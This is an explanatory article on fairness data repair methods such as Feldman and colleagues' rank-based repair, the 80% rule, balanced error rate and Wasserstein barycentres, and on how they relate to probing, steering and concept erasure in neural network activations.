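# Fairness data repair and the editing of neural network representations

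## Two kinds of repair: changing data and changing a model's activations

Fairness data repair is a family of statistical methods for altering data about people before anyone uses it to build a decision-making program. The methods change recorded features, such as test scores or incomes, so that their values have the same distribution in each group, such as women and men. Fully repaired features carry no information about which group a person belongs to, so a program that uses only those features selects the same share of each group. Computer scientists have developed these methods since the mid-2010s, usually with hiring, lending and criminal sentencing as examples.

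A separate line of research edits neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots. A network computes long lists of numbers as it turns a question into an answer. Researchers can often find the pattern in those numbers that goes with a particular concept, such as a person's race, the truth of a statement, or a refusal to help. They can then weaken or strengthen the pattern by changing the numbers while the network runs. Much of this work aims to make models more truthful or safer and doesn't deal with discrimination. But many of the edits use the same mathematics as data repair, and some researchers now treat the two as one problem.

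### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, whose use in decisions the law restricts. Suppose an employer wants to train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, to label job applicants "hire" or "reject". The employer's table of past applicants has columns for sex, school, postcode, experience and test results. Deleting the sex column may not keep sex out of the decisions, because a classifier can reconstruct it if the remaining columns correlate with it closely enough. del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) call deletion the naive solution in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*.

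A proxy is a feature that helps to predict the protected attribute but is not that attribute itself, and it can be as small as one line of a résumé. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, took anonymised résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Some copies named Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, and others named Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly white. Language models that screened these résumés showed racial bias, although no résumé mentioned race. Karvonen and Marks concede that a college's name also indicates prestige and region, so the experiment does not isolate race perfectly.

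Weak proxies can also be combined into a stronger one. If eleven columns each predict the right group only 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, a simple majority vote among them is right about 92% of the time. Real columns are rarely independent, so the gain is usually smaller, but combining them still improves accuracy. An employer who removes only the two or three most suspicious columns may therefore achieve very little.

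This can happen without anyone intending it. If a classifier learns from the decisions of managers who favoured men, anything that predicts sex also helps predict those decisions, so the fitting procedure gives it weight. The employer cannot simply delete every proxy for sex, because those columns often also hold information relevant to the job. Years of experience, for example, may differ on average between men and women and still matter for the work. Repair is appealing because it keeps the columns and changes the values in them.

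### Disparate impact and the 80% rule

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means markedly different outcomes for groups under a rule that appears neutral. A classifier that never receives the sex column can still have a disparate impact if it relies on proxies, which are other columns that correlate with sex. The people it rejects are affected in much the same way as if it had used sex directly.

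The usual yardstick for disparate impact in computer science is the 80% rule, also known as the four-fifths rule. It is a ratio of selection rates:

selection rate of the disadvantaged group ÷ selection rate of the advantaged group

If a firm hires 40% of the women who apply and 60% of the men, the ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 0.67. That is below 0.8, so the firm fails. With the men's rate at 60%, it would have to hire at least 48% of the women to pass.

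Four American federal agencies issued the rule in 1978 as part of their guidelines on hiring tests. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) generally treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", the agencies' term for disparate impact. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap may also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on only a few applicants.

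Programmers who borrow the rule tend to drop those exceptions. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, point out that it was a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to investigate, and that developers who treat it as a legal test of discrimination are mistaken. Their main statistical objection is that the ratio measures the size of a gap without accounting for the possibility that the gap arose by chance. A firm that hires 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men has the same ratio as a firm that hires 4 of 10 women and 6 of 10 men. At the small firm, hiring one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.83 and turn a fail into a pass.

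The EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the White House was reviewing the proposal. Rescinding the guidelines would leave disparate impact in the law, because Congress wrote it into statute. It would also make little difference to the research, which uses the ratio as a measurement.

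The step from measuring disparate impact to repairing data came with Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. They imagine two people. Alice runs a hiring algorithm and claims to use only the unprotected features. Bob has to check that the algorithm has no disparate impact, but he may not look inside it; all he has is the data. Feldman and colleagues propose that Bob try to predict the protected attribute from the other features. If he cannot do it, then neither can Alice's algorithm, whatever it is, and it has nothing with which to separate the groups. (They score Bob's attempts with the balanced error rate, the average of his error rates on the two groups.)

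This moves the question of fairness from the algorithm to the data, so Alice can keep her algorithm secret. If Bob's predictions are good, one remedy that leaves the algorithm alone is to change the unprotected features until his predictions fail, while keeping the recorded outcomes as they were. Alice can then train any classifier she likes on the changed data. Del Barrio and colleagues note that many companies would find a demand to rebuild their models too intrusive, and that some could not comply.

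The scheme depends on trust, because Feldman and colleagues assume that Alice is honest when she says she does not use the protected attribute. Repaired features offer no protection if an employer keeps the original features and uses them instead.

### Activations, probes and edits

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers. Each layer takes in numbers, computes new ones and passes them to the next. An activation is the vector, or list of numbers, that the network computes at one layer for one input. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a separate activation for every token at every layer. In a large model, each activation has thousands of entries. Engineers do not decide what the entries stand for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what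 they learn".

One way to find out what an activation contains is to train a probe, a classifier that predicts a concept from activations. A researcher runs the network on inputs with known labels, records the activations at some layer, and fits the classifier to them without changing the network. The term goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which used linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. For a whole passage of text, it can average this sum over the tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which compares several probes for Google's models, defines its simplest one this way.

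Barez and colleagues date the first wave of probing research to 2016 to 2019, when researchers looked for information such as syntactic categories and sentence length in the activations of language models and found a great deal of it. It was less clear what these results meant. A probe that does well on new inputs shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the network uses it. A poor result from a linear probe is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that the probe did not find a flat boundary separating the classes, and the activations may still encode the information nonlinearly.

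In the hiring story, Bob is in effect running a probe. He trains a classifier to predict each person's label (man or woman) from a vector (their row of the table). His success shows that Alice's algorithm could discriminate, but not whether it does.

Researchers can change a model's activations as well as read them. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step procedure. Researchers find out how the model represents a concept, then use that knowledge to alter the representation on new inputs. With honesty, for example, they give the model one set of prompts instructing it to be honest and another instructing it to lie, and record the activations for both. They subtract the average "lie" activations from the average "honest" ones to get a vector, which one can think of as the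 direction of honesty. For a new question, they add a multiple of that vector to the activations at a chosen layer, and the network continues from the altered activations.

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change its behaviour. It doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) says steering is popular because it usually needs less data than further training and takes few resources to apply. Users can switch it off if they dislike the effect.

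### The common template

Repairing the hiring table and editing the network follow the same procedure. Both start with two labelled sets of vectors and apply a map, meaning a rule that turns each vector into a new one, to make the two sets' distributions alike. A later decision-maker then receives only the mapped vectors.

| | Repairing data | Editing activations |
|---|---|---|
| The vectors | Rows of a table, one per person | Activations at one layer |
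| The labels | Groups, such as women and men | Presence or absence of a concept |
| The later decision-maker | A separate classifier | The network's remaining layers |

Identical distributions are desirable because they make selection rates equal under any decision rule. Let X be a person's features, T the map and g the rule. If T(X) has the same distribution in both groups, so does g(T(X)), because g depends only on T(X). The ratio of selection rates in the 80% rule is then exactly 1. In del Barrio and colleagues' version, T may be a different formula for each group.

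Suppose women average 60 on a test and men average 70, and the scores are spread the same way within each group. Adding 5 points to every woman's score and subtracting 5 from every man's moves both averages to 65 and makes the two distributions identical, so any cut-off passes the same share of each group. Karvonen and Marks do something similar inside a language model. They compute the average activation for each of two demographic groups, take the direction from one average to the other, and find the midpoint along it. As the model runs, they shift every activation along that direction to the midpoint. The adjusted test scores still vary within each group, whereas the shifted activations all have the same value along that direction and can vary only in the others.

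Researchers on both sides have noticed the similarity. Concept erasure transforms activations or other representations so that probes can no longer predict a concept. Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, describes its aim as making the concept unpredictable while keeping as much unrelated information as possible. Feldman and colleagues had the same aim for a table of job applicants. *Representation Surgery* (2024) presents its steering functions as tools for both controlling generated text and improving fairness. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) removes the influence of a sensitive feature with a steering vector and a strength setting, where zero leaves the model unchanged and higher values correct it more. To choose the strength, it tries a range of values and measures how much accuracy is lost at each, a common procedure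 in fairness research. Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, make the connection most directly by treating the steering of data and the steering of a language model's internal representations as a single problem and applying one method to both.

Although the two kinds of repair share a template, their results can differ because of a difference in the last row of the table. An employer normally trains the classifier after the repair, on repaired data, so the classifier can adapt. The remaining layers of a network were trained on unedited activations, and an edit may give them vectors unlike any they have processed before. It is also harder to be sure that these layers receive only mapped vectors. If the edit covers some tokens and skips others, the later layers can still pick up the concept from the skipped tokens.

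It is an open question whether the guarantees of data repair carry over to networks. The argument above requires identical distributions, and matching two averages does not generally make the distributions identical. This requirement is severe even for ordinary data. Sharma and colleagues observe that fairness under every possible later classifier requires nearly identical groups, a requirement they call "absurd".

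A repair method can lose its guarantee in a new setting and still keep all its defects. Repair can destroy useful information along with unwanted information, and it depends on correct group labels.

Data repair also raises legal objections. A repair that adds points to women's scores and subtracts them from men's closely resembles disparate treatment, whatever its purpose. It is less clear whether the same objection applies to editing a network's activations, which may not use anyone's recorded sex, or whether it matters when the edit suppresses a model's tendency to deceive, which no law protects.

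## What it means to say an attribute has been removed

Bob's attempt to predict each applicant's sex from the other columns suggests a definition of removal. Sex has been removed from the data when nobody can predict it from what remains better than by guessing.

Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of Bob's success. If 90% of the applicants are men, he can label everyone a man and be right 90% of the time, having learned nothing from the features. Feldman and colleagues therefore use the balanced error rate (BER), which gives both groups equal weight however small one of them is. For a predictor f that labels people as women or men,

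BER(f) = ½ × (share of women whom f labels men + share of men whom f labels women)

A predictor that labels everyone a man is wrong about every woman and right about every man, so its BER is 0.5. Tossing a coin also gives 0.5, and a perfect predictor scores 0. If Bob scores above 0.5, he can swap his labels and score below it, so 0.5 is the worst a sensible predictor can do.

Feldman and colleagues call an attribute ε-predictable if some predictor has a BER of ε or less, and a data set ε-fair if every predictor has a BER above ε. Covering every predictor makes ε-fairness easy to define but hard to check, because Bob would have to rule out even predictors he doesn't know about.

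### Why a biased hiring rule is also a predictor of sex

The main theorem of Feldman and colleagues shows that a sufficiently lopsided hiring rule is already a predictor of sex, though perhaps a poor one. This is true even if the employer is only looking for good workers and has no interest in guessing anyone's sex.

The proof takes the hiring rule and relabels its output. "Hire" becomes "man" and "reject" becomes "woman". The relabelled rule is wrong about the women it would hire and the men it would reject. Let β be the share of women it hires and m the share of men. Then

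BER = ½ × (β + 1 − m) = ½ − ½ × (m − β)

so the BER depends only on the gap between the two hiring rates. Disparate impact under the 80% rule means that β ÷ m is 0.8 or less (Feldman and colleagues count exactly 0.8 as a failure). That is the same as saying that m is at least 1.25β, which makes the gap at least β/4. Half of that gap comes off the ½, so the BER is at most

ε = 1/2 − β/8

For the firm that hires 40% of women and 60% of men, the relabelled rule is wrong about 40% of each group, so its BER is 0.40. This is below the threshold of 0.45 for β = 0.4, as expected from the firm's ratio of 0.67. If the firm had hired 50% of the men, its ratio would have been 0.8 and its BER exactly 0.45.

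The argument also works in reverse. If Alice had a predictor of sex with a BER at or below the threshold, she could hire exactly the people it labels men, and her ratio would be 0.8 or lower. The theorem therefore states that a data set allows disparate impact if and only if the protected attribute is (1/2 − β/8)-predictable from it.

Bob can therefore test for disparate impact by training a predictor of sex with the lowest BER he can manage, estimating β from the recorded outcomes, and comparing his BER with the threshold. If his BER is above the threshold, he can certify that there is no disparate impact, because a high error means that he is predicting sex poorly from the data. One sentence in the paper's account of its experiments mistakenly places disparate impact above the threshold, but the proof and the description of the algorithm correctly place it below.

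Feldman and colleagues tried the test on three data sets: promotion exam results for 118 firefighters, 1,000 German credit records and 48,842 American income records. They tested each in its original form and in 20 repaired versions. No data set that passed comfortably produced a ratio far below 0.8. A few that passed narrowly did fall short, which the paper attributes to error in estimating β. The result is only mildly encouraging, because the classifiers in Alice's role were ordinary ones trained to be accurate, and the certificate is supposed to hold even against a classifier designed to discriminate.

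### Equal distributions bind every later classifier

How low can Bob's BER go? Del Barrio and colleagues give an exact answer:

lowest achievable BER = ½ × (1 − total variation distance)

The total variation distance between two groups is the largest difference in probability that they show on any set of feature values. It runs from 0, when the groups' distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap at all. Suppose the only feature is a test result in three bands:

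| Band | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 30% |
| Middle | 30% | 30% |
| High | 20% | 40% |

Bob's best strategy is to guess, for each band, the group in which that band is more common. He labels low scorers women and high scorers men. The middle band is equally common in both groups, so he can label those people men too. He is then wrong about 50% of the women and 30% of the men, for a BER of 0.40. The total variation distance is 0.2, the difference between the groups in the high band, and ½ × (1 − 0.2) gives the same BER of 0.40. No method can do better, because the errors come from the overlap between the two groups' scores.

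The same distance limits Alice. However her classifier works, it accepts the people whose feature values fall in a particular set. The total variation distance is the largest gap between the two groups' probabilities on any set, so her hiring rates for the groups cannot differ by more than 20 percentage points. If the distributions are identical, the rates cannot differ at all, even under a rule that someone trains years later to discriminate.

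Some developers build this bound into training. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) describes training the program that transforms the data against an adversary that tries to predict the protected attribute. The score of the best possible adversary caps the disparity of any later classifier. A weaker adversary scores lower, and a later classifier's disparity may exceed that score.

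### Where the guarantee gives way

Bob's test has the same weakness. Feldman and colleagues assume that his predictor is optimal, but in practice it won't be. Minimising the BER is NP-hard even for linear predictors, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general. They instead use a support vector machine, a standard classifier that minimises a more tractable substitute. The resulting error is dangerous because a poor predictor has a high BER, so Bob certifies data that he would reject if he had a better predictor.

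In *FARE*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) show how much the choice of predictor can matter. They transformed a set of health records to hide patients' ages and trained a small neural network on the result. Its rates of positive predictions for the two age groups differed by 26.2 percentage points. They then trained 24 more classifiers of various types on the same transformed records, half for accuracy and half for maximum unfairness. Some had larger gaps than the first network, including some trained only for accuracy, so an audit that used only the first network would have understated the possible disparity.

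Jovanović and colleagues make the best predictor computable by using a decision tree to sort people into a limited number of cells. Everyone in a cell receives identical features, which loses some detail. The best predictor then needs only the make-up of each cell, which they estimate by counting, with a margin for sampling error. For the health records, this gave a cap of 39.1 points at 95% confidence, and all 24 classifiers stayed under it. A gap of 39 points is far from removal, but the cap applies to any classifier trained on those features.

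A second problem is the choice of β. Del Barrio and colleagues restate the theorem for one classifier at a time, using that classifier's own selection rate, but Bob has to take β from past outcomes, and Alice's next rule may be far more selective. Suppose women and men differ only in a rare credential, which 2% of women and 8% of men hold. The total variation distance is 0.06, so Bob's best possible BER is 0.47. If the firm used to hire 40% of women, his threshold is 0.45, and the data pass because 0.47 is above it. If Alice then hires only people with the credential, the ratio of women's hiring rate to men's is 0.02 ÷ 0.08, or 0.25.

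The threshold for her new rule would have been 0.4975, which almost no real data set could exceed. As β approaches 0, the threshold approaches 0.5 and the theorem becomes vacuous. Bob can protect himself by using the lowest selection rate he thinks plausible, but he will then be able to certify very few data sets.

Feldman and colleagues argue that a company could make its discrimination harder to detect by interviewing many minority candidates and hiring few of them, which lowers β. This loophole looks narrower than they suggest. If the company still hires 60% of the majority candidates, a tiny β widens the gap between the groups' hiring rates, and the BER drops to around 0.2. The BER fails to reveal discrimination when the company hires hardly anyone from either group.

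The certificate also applies only to the people in the sample. Feldman and colleagues define disparate impact on the given data set, without reference to a wider population or to statistical significance. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no transformation of data can guarantee equal selection rates in every population, unless it is so crude that a rule can only accept everyone or reject everyone. Any other rule accepts some kinds of applicants and rejects others, so there is always a possible population in which it would accept everyone in one group and reject everyone in the other.

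Their example is a transformation fitted to 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from another, which a bank branch then applies to 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. The change in group sizes is harmless in itself, because selection rates and the BER treat each group separately. The guarantee is at risk because one branch's applicants probably differ from the larger groups in income or age. Real shifts will rarely be as extreme as the proof allows, but how much of the guarantee still holds under them has to be measured.

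Even without a shift, a small sample may mislead. *A Central Limit Theorem for L_p transportation cost* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2018) gives a test whose null hypothesis is that two groups' scores differ by at least a chosen amount. This is sensible, because concluding that the scores are closer than that then requires evidence. The paper's application to fairness covers the scores of only one classifier, so it does not limit how much another classifier's scores could differ between the groups.

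The certificate also doesn't cover what happens when someone combines the certified features with other information. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example that is easy to adapt to hiring. Suppose half the applicants are women, half come from the north, and sex and region are unrelated. A feature equals 1 for northern women and southern men, and 0 for everyone else. Neither the feature nor region helps predict sex on its own, but together they reveal it exactly.

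Finally, making an attribute unpredictable can also make the data useless, and the BER for that attribute doesn't measure this loss. Replacing every feature with the number 7, for example, gives a BER of 0.5. When Feldman and colleagues fully repaired the German credit records with respect to age, their classifier's balanced accuracy at separating good risks from bad fell from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. When the income records were repaired for gender, it fell by only about two points.

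It also gives no assurance to individuals. If each woman's test score were replaced with a random draw from the men's scores, the two distributions would match, and any cut-off would pass equal shares of women and men. But the employer would be choosing men on their results and women at random. Repair methods usually try to avoid this by keeping people in order within their group, but that is an extra requirement that the BER doesn't enforce.

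### Three strengths of claim

Researchers who report removing an attribute may mean that no classifier can predict it, that no classifier of a certain type can, or that the classifier they tried could not.

Every classifier will fail to predict the attribute from the edited data if, and only if, the data has the same distribution in every group. Researchers can prove that the distributions are equal when they know them completely, or under assumptions when they don't. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) takes the second approach for the activations of language models. Its theorem assumes that the edited activations are statistically independent of the concept, which already rules out every predictor. It also assumes that the original activations can be reconstructed from the edited ones and the concept label, and concludes that the edit removes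 no other information. The paper acknowledges that training on a finite sample may not achieve either condition, so it relies on experiments for actual models.

A claim about one class of classifiers is easier to prove than one about all classifiers. Linear guardedness, for example, concerns only linear probes. Some methods cover a larger class by mapping activations into a much richer space and erasing the concept linearly there. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that these methods protect only against predictors that are linear in that same space. In their experiments, suitable nonlinear classifiers could still partly recover attributes after several earlier kinds of erasure.

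Most experiments, including Bob's test as Feldman and colleagues ran it, support only the weakest claim, that a particular classifier failed. Sometimes the evidence is even weaker. After one common linear erasure method, as He and colleagues note, a linear probe fitted to the same data must score at chance by construction, so its failure is not evidence about new data. Failure on fresh data is real evidence, though only about that probe. Simai and colleagues make a similar complaint about earlier nonlinear methods, whose strong test results leave it uncertain whether the attribute is gone "or merely harder to recover". No number of failed predictors can prove that no classifier can recover the attribute, though a single predictor that succeeds on fresh data would refute that claim.

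## Full repair: moving every group to one common distribution

Full repair gives every group the same distribution. The difficulty lies in doing this while keeping the differences between people within each group.

### Repairing one feature by rank

Feldman and colleagues repair a numerical feature in two steps. They find a person's rank within his or her own group, meaning the share of the group with a value no higher. Then they replace the value with the one that has the same rank in a common distribution:

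repaired value = F_A⁻¹(F_s(y))

Here F_s(y) is the rank of the value y in group s, and F_A⁻¹ turns a rank back into a value in the common distribution A. The value of A at each rank is the median of the groups' values at that rank. With two groups, this is the midpoint between their values.

Their illustration uses invented SAT scores. Women's scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 550 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 100. Men's scores average 400, with a standard deviation of 50. Taking the midpoint at every rank gives a normal distribution with an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are each two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625. (The paper calls this the 95th percentile, but it is about the 98th.) In this example the whole repair comes down to one formula per group:

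women: 475 + 0.75 × (score − 550)

men: 475 + 1.5 × (score − 400)

This map is group-aware, meaning its formula depends on the person's group label. A woman who scored 500 receives 437.5, while a man with the same score receives 625. Race-norming, the old practice of ranking job applicants only against others of their own race, worked much the same way.

Feldman and colleagues prove that the repaired feature has the same distribution in every group and that people keep their order within their group, a property they call strong rank preservation. An employer who hires from the top down will therefore reach the women in the same order as before, and likewise the men, but the repair changes how the two groups are interleaved.

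The proof assumes that every group has someone at every rank, which is never quite true of a real sample. Feldman and colleagues therefore divide every other group into as many buckets as the smallest group has members, and represent each bucket by its median value. If 30 women and 300 men apply, there are 30 buckets with ten men in each, and all ten men in a bucket receive the same repaired value. The size of the smallest group thus limits how finely the repaired data can distinguish people. The method also works only on values that can be ordered, so they first delete columns such as occupation.

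### Optimal transport and the barycentre

Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement, measured here by squared distance. With a single feature, the optimal plan always matches rank to rank, as Feldman and colleagues do, which keeps people in order. Suppose two people have the values 1 and 2, and the target values are 3 and 5. Sending 1 to 3 and 2 to 5 gives a total of 4 + 9 = 13, whereas crossing them over gives 16 + 1 = 17.

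The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the square root of the smallest average squared distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other. For two normal distributions of a single feature, the squared Wasserstein distance is the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. The distance between the women's and men's test scores is therefore √(150² + 50²), or about 158 points.

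The Wasserstein barycentre of several distributions is a kind of average: the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of squared Wasserstein distances to them. In the example, the barycentre is the common distribution, a single bell curve centred on 475. Pooling the scores of equal numbers of women and men would instead give a distribution with a tall cluster of men around 400 and a long tail of high-scoring women.

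del Barrio and colleagues weight the barycentre by each group's share of the population. If women are only 20% of the applicants, the common distribution has an average of 430 and a standard deviation of 60, much closer to the men's. The average squared movement per applicant drops from 6,250 with the midpoint to 4,000. But the women's distribution now moves about 126 points and the men's only 32. Minimising the total cost means that the smaller group does most of the moving.

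### What the barycentre does for accuracy

Del Barrio and colleagues justify the barycentre with a bound on the extra error that repair causes. The extra error is the error rate of the best possible classifier on the repaired features minus that of the best possible classifier on the original features and the group label.

The argument starts from a person's chance of success given the features. The best rule predicts success when this chance is above one half. Repair can change the prediction only if the chance at the old feature values and the chance at the new ones lie on opposite sides of one half. When that happens, the expected cost is at most twice the difference between the two chances. And if the chance never changes by more than K for each unit of movement in the features, the difference is at most K times the distance the person moved. Averaging over everyone gives

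extra error ≤ 2√2 × K × √(sum over groups of share × squared Wasserstein distance to the common distribution)

K describes the world, so the repairer cannot change it. The sum under the root depends on which common distribution the repairer chooses, and the barycentre is defined as the distribution that minimizes this sum. For two groups, the minimum is the product of their shares times the squared distance between their distributions.

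In the test-score example with equal numbers of women and men, the root is 79 points. If ten extra test points never raise the chance of success by more than one percentage point, K is 0.001 and the bound is about 22 percentage points, which is too loose to reassure an employer much.

The proof also has a gap. It applies the old best rule to the repaired features, and that rule can still use the group label, which the classifier on the repaired data doesn't have. Suppose women and men have identical test scores, and a past manager hired every man and no woman. No score needs to move, so the bound promises no loss at all. Yet a classifier that knows each person's sex reproduces the manager's decisions perfectly, and one that doesn't is right only half the time. The bound is safe if people with the same features have the same chance of success whatever their group. (In this example few people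 would want the lost accuracy back. Feldman and colleagues make the same point about accuracy that came from past discrimination.)

A smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller loss either. With one continuous feature, the choice of common distribution makes no difference to a classifier trained after the repair. People have the same ranks whether the repaired scores centre on 475 or 430, so the employer can pick a cut-off that hires the same people. The choice matters when the classifier is already fixed or the repair moves several features together. Del Barrio and colleagues concede that their bound "only provides some guidelines" and present the barycentre as a reasonable and feasible choice.

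The case for the barycentre is much stronger when repairing numerical predictions, such as expected salaries. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) shows how to minimise squared error when predictions must have the same distribution in every group: make the best possible predictions using the group label, then move each group's predictions to their barycentre. The extra squared error exactly equals the weighted sum of squared distances. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) gives the same characterisation. However, someone who repairs a table of features before anybody has decided what to predict from it has no predictions to move, and must rely on the looser argument.

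### Why repairing features one at a time can fail

Feldman and colleagues prove their result for a single feature. They repair a table with many columns one column at a time, which can leave the groups easy to tell apart.

Suppose each applicant has two test scores, and each score is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. In the first group the two scores have a correlation of +0.8, so people who do well on one test usually do well on the other. In the second group the correlation is −0.8. Each score on its own has the same distribution in both groups, so repairing the columns one at a time changes nothing.

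Bob can still multiply the two scores and guess the first group if the product is positive and the second if it is negative. For normal scores with correlation r, the chance that the product is positive is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, which is 0.795 when r is 0.8. Bob is therefore right about 80% of the time in each group, and his BER is about 0.2.

An employer could exploit this unintentionally. For example, a rule that accepts applicants with above-average scores on both tests accepts 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, a ratio of 0.26, which is far below the 0.8 threshold.

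Removing the difference requires moving both scores together, which del Barrio and colleagues do by computing optimal transport on all the features at once. In this example, the two scores are uncorrelated in the barycentre. To reach it, the repair shrinks the sum of the two scores by a third and doubles the difference between them for each person in the first group. In the second group, it doubles the sum and shrinks the difference by a third.

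This repair makes the groups identical but does not preserve rank within each group. Suppose one person in the first group scores 1 on both tests, and another scores 0.9 on the first and 0.5 on the second. After the repair, the first person has 0.67 on both tests, and the second has 0.87 and 0.07. The second person is now ahead on the first test, so an employer who looked only at that test would prefer the weaker candidate. No repair can make the groups identical here and preserve the order within each group on each test, because preserving the order would also preserve the groups' opposite correlations.

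### Small samples and split records

Even a perfect plan for two smooth distributions is hard to apply to a finite list of people. Del Barrio and colleagues give an example with 4 people in one group and 7 in the other. If each group has a total weight of 1, each person weighs 1/4 in the smaller group and 1/7 in the larger, so no one-to-one matching can balance the weights.

An optimal plan may therefore split a person's weight between several destinations. In the example, the first member of the smaller group sends 1/7 of weight to the first member of the larger group and the remaining 3/28 to the second. Averaging each person's destinations restores one record per person, but the repaired records of the two groups then fall in different places. The smaller group's four points cannot have the same distribution as the larger group's seven different points, so a classifier may still be able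 to separate the groups.

Del Barrio and colleagues instead keep every piece. For each pair of people the plan links, they create a point on the line between the two records and put one copy in each group, with the weight the plan gives that link. In the example, both groups end up with the same ten weighted points, so their distributions are identical and every classifier selects the same weighted share of each group.

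An employer still has to make a single decision about each applicant. If one piece of an applicant's record passes and another fails, the employer could draw a piece at random, with probabilities given by the weights. *Matching Code and Law* (2017) notes that transport between discrete distributions generally requires randomisation. The first person in the example would get one version of the record with probability 4/7 and the other with probability 3/7. Two applicants with identical records could then receive different decisions, which may be hard to explain to the one who was rejected.

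Larger samples make the pieces of each record more alike, but they make the plan harder to compute. A plan for 20,000 women and 20,000 men is a table with 400 million entries. *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (Montesuma, Bendou and Gartrell, 2025) draws small random batches from each group instead of loading all the data at once, and reports speeds 2 to 50 times those of earlier point-based methods. The paper also notes that a barycentre made of a fixed number of points need not be unique, so two analysts who repair the same data could get different common distributions.

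### Results on real data

Full repair lowers accuracy much more on some data sets than on others. Feldman and colleagues found that their classifier's balanced accuracy fell from about 74% to 72% on the income records, but fell to chance on the German credit records. They suspect that the difference comes from the data, because other fairness methods also reduced accuracy on the credit records.

The repair keeps people in the same order within each age group on every feature, so it is still odd that nothing useful survived. Noise and ties may explain part of the collapse, because the credit data cover only 1,000 people, a third of them held out for testing, and many of the columns have just a few possible values. The small loss on the income data, two points, leaves out whatever the unordered columns were worth, because Feldman and colleagues deleted those columns before measuring the 74%.

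They also repaired the income data for gender and race together, treating white women, white men, non-white women and non-white men as four groups. The loss was close to the larger of the losses from repairing for gender or race alone, rather than their sum. They credit this partly to the size of the data set, which left enough people in each of the four groups.

Del Barrio and colleagues tested several versions of repair on the same income data. They trained two classifiers, a logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the features, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The training data covered 27,325 people and included age, education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours. They then repaired the records of 2,500 other people and ran both classifiers on them. The ratio in the table is the women's rate of high-income predictions divided by the men's.

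| Repair | Logistic regression: error | Logistic regression: ratio | Random forest: error | Random forest: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 0.50 | 16.8% | 0.48 |
| All features together, records split | 20.8% | 1.00 | 20.5% | 1.00 |
| All features together, records averaged | 21.8% | 0.94 | 22.7% | 1.10 |
| One feature at a time | 21.3% | 0.94 | 21.5% | 1.09 |

Splitting the records gave the lowest error of the three repairs with both classifiers. It barely raised the logistic regression's error, but it raised the random forest's by 3.7 points. That increase removed nearly half of the forest's advantage over a program that labels everyone a low earner. Such a program would be wrong about 25% of the time, because only about a quarter of the people in the income data earn over $50,000.

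The ratio of exactly 1 is weaker evidence than it seems, because Del Barrio and colleagues measured it on the same 2,500 people they used to fit the repair, so splitting the records had to produce a 1. The 95% confidence intervals for the other two repairs all include 1, so a sample of this size cannot show that they did worse on fairness. The classifiers, like the later layers of an edited network, learned from unrepaired data, and retraining them on repaired records might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

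*A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) is the broadest comparison that includes Feldman and colleagues' repair. It isn't fully independent, because three of its authors also worked on the original repair paper. The researchers compared the repair with three methods that modify the classifier instead, using five data sets and splitting each at random into training and test data ten times. No method was both the fairest and the most accurate in every case. The repair's accuracy depended on which classifier they trained afterwards and how they coded the data, but its fairness was much less sensitive to these choices.

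Friedler and colleagues were more surprised by how much the fairness scores changed from one random split to the next. A single split, which is all that many earlier papers reported, can therefore make a method look better or worse than it is. One of their data sets was the exam results of the 118 firefighters. A test set of one third has only 39 people, so a few promotions can change the ratio a lot.

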